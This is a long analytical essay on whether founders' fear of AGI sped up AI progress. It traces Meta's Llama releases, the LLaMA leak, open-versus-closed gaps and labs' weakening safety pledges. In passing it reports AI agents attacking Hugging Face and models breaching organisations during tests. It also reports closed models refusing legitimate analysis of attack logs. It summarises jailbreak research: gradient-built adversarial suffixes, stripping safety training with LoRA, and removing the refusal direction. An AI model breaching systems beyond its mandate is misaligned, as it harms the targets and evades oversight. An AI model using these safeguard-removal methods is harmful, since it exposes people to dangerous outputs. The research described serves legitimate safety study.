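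This objection doesn't excuse Meta, which also got lower grades than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in each of the other five areas. These included current harms, where a company can do well without believing in superintelligence. Even the leaders did poorly on existential safety, where Anthropic's D+ was one of the two highest grades and a reviewer called its plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

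### The other labs' failures in 2026

The labs with worried founders also broke rules and weakened promises in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed the same month that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Three companies with quite different beliefs made much the same mistake within a few months.

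Frontier labs also weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic had promised to stop on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it made this depend partly on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if rivals have weaker ones, and its leaders can override its internal safety advisers. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that Google DeepMind had effectively abandoned its earlier commitment to pause, and that Meta had backslid too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place. Anthropic feared the risks of AI and Meta, until recently, mostly didn't, so competition explains why both retreated better than their beliefs do.

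Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

### Belief, law and competition

Leaders' beliefs about the risk probably explain which labs acted first. Anthropic published a policy on catastrophic risk in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and DeepMind in May 2024. Meta published its own in February 2025, almost seventeen months after Anthropic, and only after signing a public commitment with a deadline. The other three labs' policies covered AI systems acting autonomously from the start. Meta added loss of control to its policy in April 2026, after LeCun had left and Wang had taken charge.

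A California law, SB 53, explains the April 2026 version at least as well. Since January 2026, it has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Meta uses in its new definition of a frontier model. The law counts a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. It also requires developers to give the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". Meta's new version includes an internal-use report and a reporting channel for employees described in almost the same words as the law. Meta might have added loss of control under Wang anyway, but it would have had to address it under LeCun too.

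In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act applies to Meta whether it signs or not, so the refusal shows more about its attitude to regulators than about its safety work. Mistral, which two of LLaMA's authors helped found, signed the code and then came last in the 2026 index.

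Musk's xAI is the clearest evidence that a founder's fear of AI isn't enough to ensure good safety practice. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive, and his worries about DeepMind helped start OpenAI. Yet xAI scored 0.65 in the index, half of Meta's score, and reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Fear also isn't always necessary for a particular safeguard, since Meta's refusals of dangerous biology questions were stronger than those of three rivals in Meta's own tests. The three highest-scoring companies all had founders who feared AGI, but the index covered only nine companies and xAI is a counterexample, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

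Meta's work on the worst risks owes a lot to people who took them seriously before it did. Anthropic set out thresholds, and the safeguards each would trigger, well before Meta. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies of this kind, including Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Most of the twelve were not founded out of fear of AGI. When Meta chose example limits for loss of control, it used two outside tests. Agentic Misalignment came from Anthropic, and MASK came from Scale AI, Wang's former company, and the Center for AI Safety, whose statement on extinction Meta's leaders had declined to sign in 2023.

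## Whether Llama's open releases sped up AI more than OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did

Between 2023 and 2025 Meta released the weights of its best language models, while OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic kept theirs private. If this sped up AI more than anything the three labs did, Habryka's claim is much weaker, because the largest contribution would have come from a company whose chief scientist found fears of AI ridiculous.

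"Speeding up AI" can mean at least four things:

1. Spreading ability, so that more people can run and change a model close to the best.
2. Drawing in investment and rivals.
3. Speeding up research, including research on safety.
4. Bringing forward the date of the best model, so that a given level of ability exists somewhere in the world sooner.

Habryka was writing about when AGI will arrive, so his claim is about how soon the best model is built. Wider use, more money and faster research can all make that happen sooner, but they don't necessarily do so.

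### The leak of LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March somebody posted the files as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People download a torrent from one another's computers, so Meta had no central copy to take down. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. The Decoder contrasted Meta with OpenAI, which had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 for fear of mass-produced false messages and let people use GPT-3 and ChatGPT only through its own servers.

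The leaked models could only continue text, and the larger ones needed expensive hardware. Programmers outside Meta dealt with both problems in about a month. Georgi Gerganov's program llama.cpp stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. This makes the model somewhat less accurate, but it shrinks the 13-billion-parameter version from 26 gigabytes to about 6.5, small enough to run on a laptop without a separate GPU.

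Microsoft researchers had already published a cheap way to fine-tune a model, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in 2021. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

LoRA fine-tunes a model by leaving a weight matrix W unchanged and training two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. A typical W in the smallest LLaMA is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. The programmer Eric Wang used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA within hours on one gaming GPU. People could also share B and A without sharing Meta's weights, which made the licence easy to sidestep.

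The examples for fine-tuning came largely from OpenAI's models. Stanford researchers announced Alpaca on 13 March. They started with 175 human-written tasks and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more, with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them cost less than $100. In the team's own blind comparison with text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. Stanford held back Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* noted the irony that bad actors would ignore the licence that careful researchers obeyed.

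Vicuna followed at the end of the month. A team from several American universities spent about $300 to fine-tune the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

These prices leave out nearly all of the cost. Meta had used 135,168 GPU-hours to pretrain the model underneath Vicuna. At $2 an hour, that is about $270,000, or 900 times what the Vicuna team paid. OpenAI had paid for the human feedback that taught ChatGPT to answer questions well. Cheap chatbots therefore got their general knowledge from Meta's model and, against OpenAI's wishes, their skill at answering questions from ChatGPT.

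The LLaMA models trained to imitate ChatGPT were also worse than they seemed. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Berkeley researchers who had built a similar model, Koala, found that they impressed human judges by copying ChatGPT's style. On more targeted tests, they closed little of the gap between the original LLaMA and ChatGPT.

### Google's leaked memo

The best-known reaction to the leak came from a Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) identified as Luke Sernau. He circulated a memo inside the company in April, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it the following month in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, saying they disagreed with it. Sernau thought Google and OpenAI had no lasting advantage. He wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He expected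 open models to overtake both companies eventually, and advised Google to publish the weights of some small models. He called Meta the "one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its design for free.

Demis Hassabis said in an interview carried by TechYes that he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions. He has been right so far on the main forecast, because open models still trail the best closed ones three and a half years later. Sernau's $100 covered only the last step. But Google did start publishing small open models, called Gemma, in February 2024, and Sernau was right about the free labour. When Meta released an open version of Muse Spark in October 2026, the programs it listed for running the model included llama.cpp, vLLM and SGLang. The last two grew out of the same Berkeley circle as Vicuna.

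### Downloads and Chinese models

Meta reported 650 million downloads of Llama and models derived from it by December 2024, and a billion by March 2025. These figures show that Llama was popular, but not how many people used it, because a company's servers may download the same files every time they restart, and a hobbyist may download ten versions without using any of them.

Some of Llama's most important users never needed the weights. In November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI released Yi, a model with 34 billion parameters. A developer soon noticed that it had Llama's structure with two components renamed. 01.AI replied that it had trained the model from scratch, and restored the usual names. DeepSeek's first general model, DeepSeek LLM, also followed Llama's design. Its largest version had 67 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so it took

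C ≈ 6 × (6.7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8 × 10²³ FLOP

or almost exactly as much as the largest Llama 2. DeepSeek reported that its model was better, particularly at code and mathematics.

Both companies used a recipe that Meta had assembled mostly from other labs' ideas and published in a paper, so the leak mattered less to them than to hobbyists. Meta showed them that this combination worked, which probably saved them a few months of experiments. By May 2024, DeepSeek had already switched to a mixture of experts with its own attention method.

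Llama then lost its place as the usual starting point for new open models. When DeepSeek published six small versions of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it built four on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Llama. Stanford researchers reported that Qwen passed Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. By August 2026 Chinese companies led in open-weight models, and The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) named models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the strongest.

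### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, the group estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by three months on average, or about 7 points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and 8 points.

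For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The time since that date is the day's lag, and Epoch averages these daily lags. To test for significance, it recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treats the open model as level if it beats the older closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and the 2026 lag would be six months if the open model had to score higher.

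Other estimates of the gap are both smaller and larger. On 17 June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and found that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, had matched a score OpenAI reached 3.4 months earlier. But *How far behind are open models* compares public tests, which developers can practise on, with private ones, and concludes that the gap is almost twice what the public tests show. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026.

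Individual lags can also be much longer than the three-month average. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that more than a year passed before Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4.

Meta deserves much of the credit for keeping the gap small in 2023 and 2024, but very little for the period since. Even in 2023, another lab was releasing a strong open model. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, with 40 billion parameters, in May, and had done most of the training before LLaMA came out. Without Meta, hobbyists would probably have had a good model to work with by the summer instead of the spring. They might have built less afterward, since Falcon had no 13-billion-parameter version that fitted easily on a laptop and no successor as strong as Llama 3.

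OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, whose founders feared AI, also spread its capabilities, but through hosted services. Anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT, and far more people used it than ever ran Llama. OpenAI could still refuse a request, watch for misuse or close an account, which Meta couldn't do with a model on somebody else's computer.

### What wider access did for attackers and defenders

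In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA. They feared spam, fraud, malware and harassment. LLaMA didn't cause the worst of these harms because it was too weak to help much with serious crime, but later models were stronger and just as hard to control. Simon Lermen and colleagues reported in October 2023 that they had removed the safety training from Llama 2's chat models for less than $200, using LoRA and one GPU. The 70-billion-parameter model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on a 13-billion-parameter Llama. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company could do nothing beyond objecting.

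Zuckerberg argues that wide access protects people. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and complained that talk among AI developers was "so filled with doom". Hugging Face's experience that summer helped his case. When it tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, the models blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

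But a balance of power works only if defenders can use a model as quickly as attackers can. In October, Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM 5.3 some security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't reached users yet. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders had the same model and had written the fixes, but users were still exposed until the update arrived. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*. The Trump administration told developers in August that it wouldn't put open-weight models through its voluntary tests, according to two people quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times.

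### Meta's licences and its change of policy

Meta called the Llama models open source, but many people dispute the label because its licences carried conditions that ordinary open-source software doesn't.

| Release | What people could download | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Weights, on application | Research only |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Weights | Companies with over 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission; nobody could use the output to improve other language models |
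| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Weights | The 700 million rule stayed; developers could train other models on the output if the names began with "Llama" |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Weights | As before, and no licence for people or companies based in the EU |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Nothing | Meta ran the model itself |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Weights of a 30-billion-parameter model | Very few (the standard Apache 2.0 licence) |
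| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Weights | Meta's own licence, free for "many developers" |

Llama's license restriction on companies with more than 700 million monthly users affected almost nobody except Meta's largest rivals, such as Google and Apple, which suggests that Meta wanted everyone except its competitors to build on Llama.

In an open letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model as it did on Apple's rules for the iPhone, and that he expected outside developers to make Llama better and cheaper to run. He also wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", because Meta didn't sell access to models. Doubters quoted in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) said that Meta had come late and wanted to disrupt the field. Both explanations can be true, because a free model takes little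 revenue from a company that sells advertising but a lot from rivals that sell models.

A year later, in his letter on personal superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, noted that he had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a big enough change in ability might make release unsafe. Meta then kept Muse Spark closed. According to Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, the new division prioritized models that Meta could keep to itself and charge for, while Llama seemed to be heading for retirement.

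Meta reversed part of this in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a home computer with one graphics card (Davison 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). In October it released Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model so far. Three days earlier it had released the stronger Muse Wonder, evidently without its weights. Meta says that Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Its 816 billion parameters would need 1,632 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the model must use roughly one byte per parameter on these machines. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that running such a model for many users still takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

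The timing fits a commercial motive a little better than a safety one. Meta kept its best model closed when it began to have something to sell, and opened an older one when Chinese companies already offered comparable models. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and reported that the model met Meta's thresholds for release. It published detailed results with the weights but said the full evaluation report would come "soon", even though the release could not be undone. Zuckerberg has also promised to give Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

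### Investment and rivals

ChatGPT drew in far more money than Llama did. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, according to the New York Times. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, and in February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Meta itself set up its generative AI group that winter. In April, Google merged its two main AI labs, DeepMind and Google Brain.

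Nvidia's sales are a rough measure of the spending that followed. Its data-centre revenue was $15.0 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023, $47.5 billion the next year and $115.2 billion the year after. The jump began in the quarter from May to July 2023, when revenue rose to $10.3 billion from $4.3 billion the quarter before. Meta released Llama 2, the first version that businesses could use freely, on 18 July, twelve days before that quarter ended, so the release can't have caused the jump, though it may have supported later demand.

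OpenAI's GPT-3 prompted several companies to train models of similar size in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. DeepMind also attracted rivals. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, described AlphaGo's victories as a "Sputnik moment" for the country, and in 2023 he founded 01.AI, the company behind Yi.

Anthropic's case is more ambiguous. According to henryaj, it had a version of Claude in private testing before ChatGPT came out, a sign of how eagerly the worried labs were building what they feared. The private testing is also evidence that a lab could have the technology without starting a rush. Anthropic has since done a lot to attract investment. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue was over $65 billion by August 2026, mostly from coding and agents.

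Llama made it cheaper to enter the AI business. A start-up could fine-tune one of Meta's models instead of paying to pretrain its own, and other companies earned money by running Llama on their servers. Two researchers who had worked on LLaMA helped found Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023, within weeks of starting up. That was a large sum for a company with no product, but about a hundredth of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

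### Research, including safety research

Meta has its best claim in research, because scientists who have a model's weights can look inside it and change it, rather than only sending it questions as they do with a closed model.

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open model weights to attack chatbots automatically. Their program added a string of odd characters to a forbidden request, then repeatedly changed the string, using the model's gradients to work out which changes would make it more likely to comply. Calculating gradients requires the weights, so they built their strings on Vicuna. The strings also worked on closed models, drawing harmful answers in up to 88% of attempts with GPT-3.5 and 54% with GPT-4, but only 2% with Claude 2. The researchers suspected that the strings transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT conversations.

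In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied how chat models refuse requests. They examined 13 open models, of which five were Llamas and two were Yi models. In each they recorded the lists of numbers inside the network while it read harmful requests and harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, r. If r has length 1 and x is the list of numbers for a token, then

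x′ = x − (x · r) r

removes whatever part of x lies along r. A model altered in this way stopped refusing harmful requests, and adding r made it refuse harmless ones. Anyone who wants to understand refusals learned something from this, and so did anyone who wants to remove them.

Both discoveries helped safety research, and outsiders could hardly have made them with ChatGPT alone. They could have used other open models, but that would have been harder in early 2023, when those models were clearly weaker. The three worried labs invented training from human feedback, published methods and data, and studied the insides of their own models, but outsiders usually could not check the results themselves. For research into how chatbots fail, Meta's releases probably did more for people outside the big labs than anything those three labs published in those years.

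Llama's open weights also helped research on making models more capable. A model like Llama 2, trained on passages of up to 4,096 tokens, reads much longer ones badly because it encodes each token's position as a rotation and the larger angles never appeared in training. In June 2023 hobbyists and Meta's own researchers found that scaling the positions down let models handle longer passages. To read 131,072 tokens, 32 times as many, a model can treat position 32,000 as position 1,000. Researchers at Nous Research and EleutherAI, two groups that work on open models, refined the idea into a method called YaRN and tested it on Llama 2. OpenAI later used YaRN in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. So an idea that outsiders developed on Meta's weights reached a leading lab, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its best models use it.

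### Whether a follower can move the frontier

The labs whose founders feared AI set the frontier throughout the Llama years. OpenAI set a new high with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic passed it with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and OpenAI moved ahead again with o1-preview that September. No Llama model led Epoch's index, and neither did Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 when it came out in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had both passed that score in February.

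This suggests an argument that Meta's releases can't have made the best model arrive sooner. A leading lab already has a stronger model than any Meta publishes, so it has no use for Meta's weights. Meta could help it only with methods, and the clearest examples, PyTorch and multi-token prediction, came from FAIR's published research and would have been available even if Meta had never released a Llama model.

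The reply is that the weights could still affect the leaders indirectly, by putting pressure on them, cutting prices and training people.

Pressure from open models is easiest to see after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Sam Altman welcomed the competition and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. On 31 January, OpenAI released o3-mini, its first reasoning model for free users. But it had announced in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so R1 may have affected who got the model more than when it came out. Cloutier and colleagues also say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, and that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 only began to compete for the coding work that made Anthropic rich in 2026. So the strongest pressure came late and from China, and Meta contributed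 a small part of it through the design that DeepSeek borrowed.

Lower prices could leave a lab with more or less money for research. Suppose a lab sells $100 million worth of tokens and a free rival forces it to halve its price. If customers then buy three times as many tokens, the lab's revenue rises to $150 million and it has more to spend on research, provided its costs per token have also fallen. If they buy only 50% more, its revenue falls to $75 million and it has less to spend. AI companies' revenues have grown enormously while prices per token fell, which fits the first case more closely, but better models and falling costs explain much of that growth.

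Llama's effect on talent is harder to measure. Thousands of people learned to fine-tune, compress and serve language models by working on Llama, and some of them must now work at leading labs. The Vicuna team also started Chatbot Arena, whose rankings gave every lab a public score to compete on. But most people who know how to train a frontier model learned at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which is why Meta spent so much to hire them in 2025.

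These indirect effects are real, but they probably add up to no more than a few months, and most of that would have come from other open models if Llama hadn't existed. OpenAI's results had a more direct effect. GPT-3 and the scaling laws showed every rich company what to build next, and ChatGPT showed them it would make money. henryaj regards the scaling results and training from human feedback as "essential" to building dangerous AI, which is probably too strong. Google trained PaLM before ChatGPT existed, with about eight times GPT-3's computation. It had also shown in 2021 that fine-tuning on written examples, without any ranking of answers, makes a model much better at following instructions. But PaLM came almost two years after GPT-3, and Google had seen OpenAI's results by then, so PaLM doesn't show how soon Google would have tried something that large without them.

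## Whether Meta would have built large language models without OpenAI and DeepMind

Meta relied on OpenAI's and DeepMind's results at nearly every stage, so the dates of its own models can't show when it would have built them alone. We can only guess what Meta would have done without the two labs, given the same money, computers and researchers. The guess should include only the researchers Meta had before its 2025 hiring, since many of the later recruits had gained their expertise at the two labs.

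### A world without DeepMind

Facebook would almost certainly have founded FAIR without DeepMind, since it already had an AI team when it bid for the company in 2013. Without AlphaZero to copy, FAIR wouldn't have built ELF OpenGo, but Llama didn't draw on Go research. The main loss would have been the Chinchilla paper, which showed developers how much text to train a model of a given size on.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier's study of how other labs came to have models like GPT-3, found that following DeepMind's rule cuts the computation needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. Meta could have afforded the extra computation. The largest LLaMA took about 21 days to train, so a run three times as long would have taken nine weeks. By 2024 Meta was also running its own experiments on the best size for a model, and would probably have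 found something like DeepMind's rule then, if not before. Without DeepMind, but with OpenAI, Meta would have taken some months longer.

But without DeepMind there might have been no OpenAI, because Elon Musk's alarm about Demis Hassabis helped to start it. Still, Sam Altman named Google as the company to beat in an email of May 2015, and Google had its own deep-learning group, so he might have founded a lab anyway, perhaps later and without Musk's money. If he hadn't, Meta would have lost OpenAI's research too, a much greater loss than DeepMind's Chinchilla paper alone.

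### A world without OpenAI

FAIR's work up to 2019 would have been fairly similar without OpenAI and DeepMind. Its RoBERTa model improved on Google's BERT, which appeared four months after OpenAI's first GPT model. Google made one version of BERT the same size as GPT to compare the two. But the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, had published a pretrained language model in 2018, before GPT, so something like RoBERTa would probably have existed by 2020.

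What FAIR would have done next is much less certain. It had a large cluster of GPUs and its own evidence, from RoBERTa, that more text and longer training helped, but some of its managers thought much bigger experiments were unaffordable or irrelevant. FAIR actually began trying to match GPT-3 more than a year after its release, even though OpenAI had published its method and results. It is hard to believe the lab would have moved faster without them.

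Cottier similarly thought that DeepMind and Google had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3, and lacked only knowledge of how useful it would be and how predictably models improve with size. The same seems true of Facebook.

Without OpenAI and DeepMind, Meta would still have had plenty of GPUs by 2023. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Mark Zuckerberg how Meta had known to order so many of Nvidia's H100s (*Mark Zuckerberg*, April 2024). Zuckerberg said Meta had been short of GPUs for Reels, its short videos, while trying to catch up with TikTok. Recommending videos from strangers meant choosing among hundreds of millions of candidates instead of thousands. He ordered enough GPUs for that, then doubled the order in case something else came along. This supports the view that money and compute were enough, because Meta needed the GPUs for a video app, which had nothing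 to do with AGI. But Zuckerberg also said he expected the extra chips to be used for recommending content.

Mark Zuckerberg described Meta's interest in general intelligence as the result of a series of product decisions. ChatGPT and the new image generators led him to set up GenAI, and at first he wasn't sure that its products would need AGI. Meta gave programming little priority in Llama 2 because it expected few people to ask about code in WhatsApp. It then found that training on code made a model better at reasoning about other things. If a rival solved reasoning while Meta had only a basic chatbot, he said, "our product is lame", so he concluded that Meta had to solve general intelligence too.

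Fear of AGI played no part in this, and Zuckerberg moved from chatbots to AGI in only about a year and a half. He might have made the same move from a different starting point. But he was reacting to rivals throughout, and without OpenAI he would have needed another company to react to.

Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had never published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling, another lab would have found either result in about six months, with a plausible range of one to eighteen months. Google was the most likely to do so, since it had invented the transformer and built very large language models before FAIR did. If Meta had then taken 23 months to follow, as it did after GPT-3, it would have matched GPT-3 in October 2022, about six months later than it did. That assumes the other lab published promptly. If it had waited until December 2021, as DeepMind did with Gopher, Meta would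 have matched GPT-3 in November 2023.

Six months is also too short an estimate for a world without OpenAI, because Cottier removed only the 2020 papers. In his scenario, the other labs still know about GPT-2 and employ people who had worked at OpenAI. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, joined DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that colleagues there began scaling up language models soon afterwards, for use in alignment research, and that GPT-3 gave them an extra push. So even the lab that came closest to replacing OpenAI was acting partly out of concern about safety.

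### A toy model of the delay

Suppose that no other lab ever showed Facebook what a huge language model could do. FAIR might still have trained one once it cost no more than an ordinary project. If an ordinary project uses an amount of compute P, and GPT-3 needs R times as much, FAIR has to wait until it can afford RP. Let the effective compute that an ordinary project can afford grow by a factor g each year. "Effective" means that better methods count too, so a method that halves the computation needed for the same result counts as doubling the compute. After t years the project can afford Pgᵗ, and the wait ends when gᵗ = R, which gives

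t = ln R / ln g

Take R = 100, a little more than the factor of 70 between RoBERTa and GPT-3. If g is 4, the delay is

4.61 / 1.39 ≈ 3.3 years

If g is 1.35, as it might be if only the hardware improved, the delay is

4.61 / 0.30 ≈ 15 years

These values of R and g are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula behaves.

The delay depends much more on g than on R. GPT-3 needed about 236,000 times as many GPU-hours as FAIR's average job. With R set to that ratio and g = 4, the formula gives a delay of about nine years, still shorter than the fifteen years it gives with R = 100 and slow growth.

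The growth rate g can be treated as the product of yearly gains from cheaper hardware, better methods and bigger budgets, for example 1.35 × 1.5 × 2, or about 4. OpenAI and DeepMind contributed to all three. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule was a better method, ChatGPT persuaded companies to raise their budgets, and the rush that followed gave Nvidia more money and more reason to improve its chips. A value of g measured in the real world would therefore be too high for a world without the two labs.

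Rethink Priorities estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that the computing for OPT-175B, about two years later, cost $1.7 million. That sevenfold fall gives a rough estimate of about 2.65 a year for the real value of g, which would make the delay 4.7 years. The uncertainty in the two costs allows a g from about 1.5 to 4.7. Much of the fall came from Nvidia's A100, up to six times as efficient as the V100 OpenAI had used, and Nvidia would have sold that chip to somebody anyway. Some of it came from publicly available software and other labs' published work. The estimate of g leaves out growing budgets.

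The formula illustrates how delay depends on growth by giving the time until the run is so cheap that nobody needs persuading. It isn't an estimate of what Facebook would have done, mainly because the lab didn't have to wait. Facebook already owned enough GPUs to train GPT-3, so one manager who believed in the idea and controlled the computers could have eliminated the delay.

### An OpenAI that wanted AGI without fearing it

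If OpenAI's founders had expected AGI to be wonderful and seen little danger in it, Meta's history would barely have changed, as long as OpenAI still introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. FAIR's engineers copied GPT-3 because of what it could do, and Zuckerberg set up GenAI because of how the public took to ChatGPT, so neither decision depended on Altman's fears about AI.

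Meta might even have started sooner if OpenAI had not feared AGI, because OpenAI would have had less reason to delay publishing. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind its Gopher paper for about nine, in both cases apparently in part to delay wide access to a powerful model. Fear of AGI therefore slowed development a little, even if it also sped it up.

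It is less clear that an OpenAI run by people who did not fear AI would have produced the same models on the same dates. Musk helped to fund OpenAI because DeepMind worried him, and Dario Amodei, who later pressed for GPT-3's scale, was already writing about AI accidents when he joined. OpenAI's work on tuning models with human feedback also began partly as safety research. Oliver Habryka guessed in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that this research removed an obstacle to selling language models, and so caused a huge rise in AI investment and possibly a race between Microsoft and Google. If he is right, an OpenAI without those fears might have built GPT-3 on time but ChatGPT late, which would also have delayed Meta's turn towards chatbots. But it could also have fine-tuned its models on written examples alone, as Google did in 2021.

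Some people wanted AGI and didn't fear it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks who has long said he wants to build a machine smarter than himself, co-founded Nnaisense in Switzerland in 2014. The company worked on industrial applications and never trained a leading language model. One small company proves little, especially as it never had anything close to OpenAI's funding. Zuckerberg has had the money and, since early 2024 at the latest, has wanted to build AGI, but he took up that goal after OpenAI had shown that large language models worked.

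Habryka's claim is weakest in the third scenario. Meta loses a lab it learned from in the other two, but not in this one, so his claim holds only if fear of AI brought OpenAI's people and money together.

### Guesses at the number of years

Nobody has measured how much sooner AI arrived because some people feared it. When Habryka published his messages, readers asked in the comments what he meant by a "quite large" effect, and several offered figures. Those figures were guesses about the date of AGI, not the date of Meta's first good language model.

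One commenter estimated the expected speed-up at around five years, without explaining the estimate, and was very angry about the speed-up. Another saw no argument for more than that, writing that unless hardware stopped improving, today's methods would become so cheap that somebody would try them within a decade. A third had thought people meant ten to forty years, and would not have given up the whole history of LessWrong, including its account of the alignment problem, to gain five years. Habryka thought it far from inevitable that AGI would come soon, so details could make a real difference, but he gave only about a 3% chance to a speed-up of more than a decade.

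The most careful argument was for a difference of less than four years. Even if the worried labs had begun ten years early, its author wrote, most of that lead would have disappeared because hardware would have kept improving without them. Video games would still have paid for faster graphics chips, and other large industries for better chip factories. Each year more people could have afforded to train a big network, until one of them attracted an investor. With years of unused computing power available, that person could have made the easy improvements very quickly, perhaps catching up within one or two generations of hardware.

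If better hardware alone makes computation 1.35 times cheaper each year, it becomes about 20 times cheaper in ten years, and the cost of GPT-3's final training run falls from $12 million to roughly $600,000. Hundreds of companies could pay that, so a late start wouldn't have to depend on Facebook or on anyone with Amodei's conviction.

The author admitted that the argument fails if progress came mostly from ideas that had to follow one another. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 mainly through better methods, some of them DeepMind's. A late starter would also have to discover such methods, though the experiments would be cheaper. By contrast, Llama 3.1 405B improved on Llama 2 largely through far more computation, and hardware that already existed would have helped a late starter a great deal with that step. Under five years therefore seems more plausible than ten or more, but the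 guesses come from a handful of people on one website, and most of them did not explain their reasoning.

### Manheim's quiet timeline

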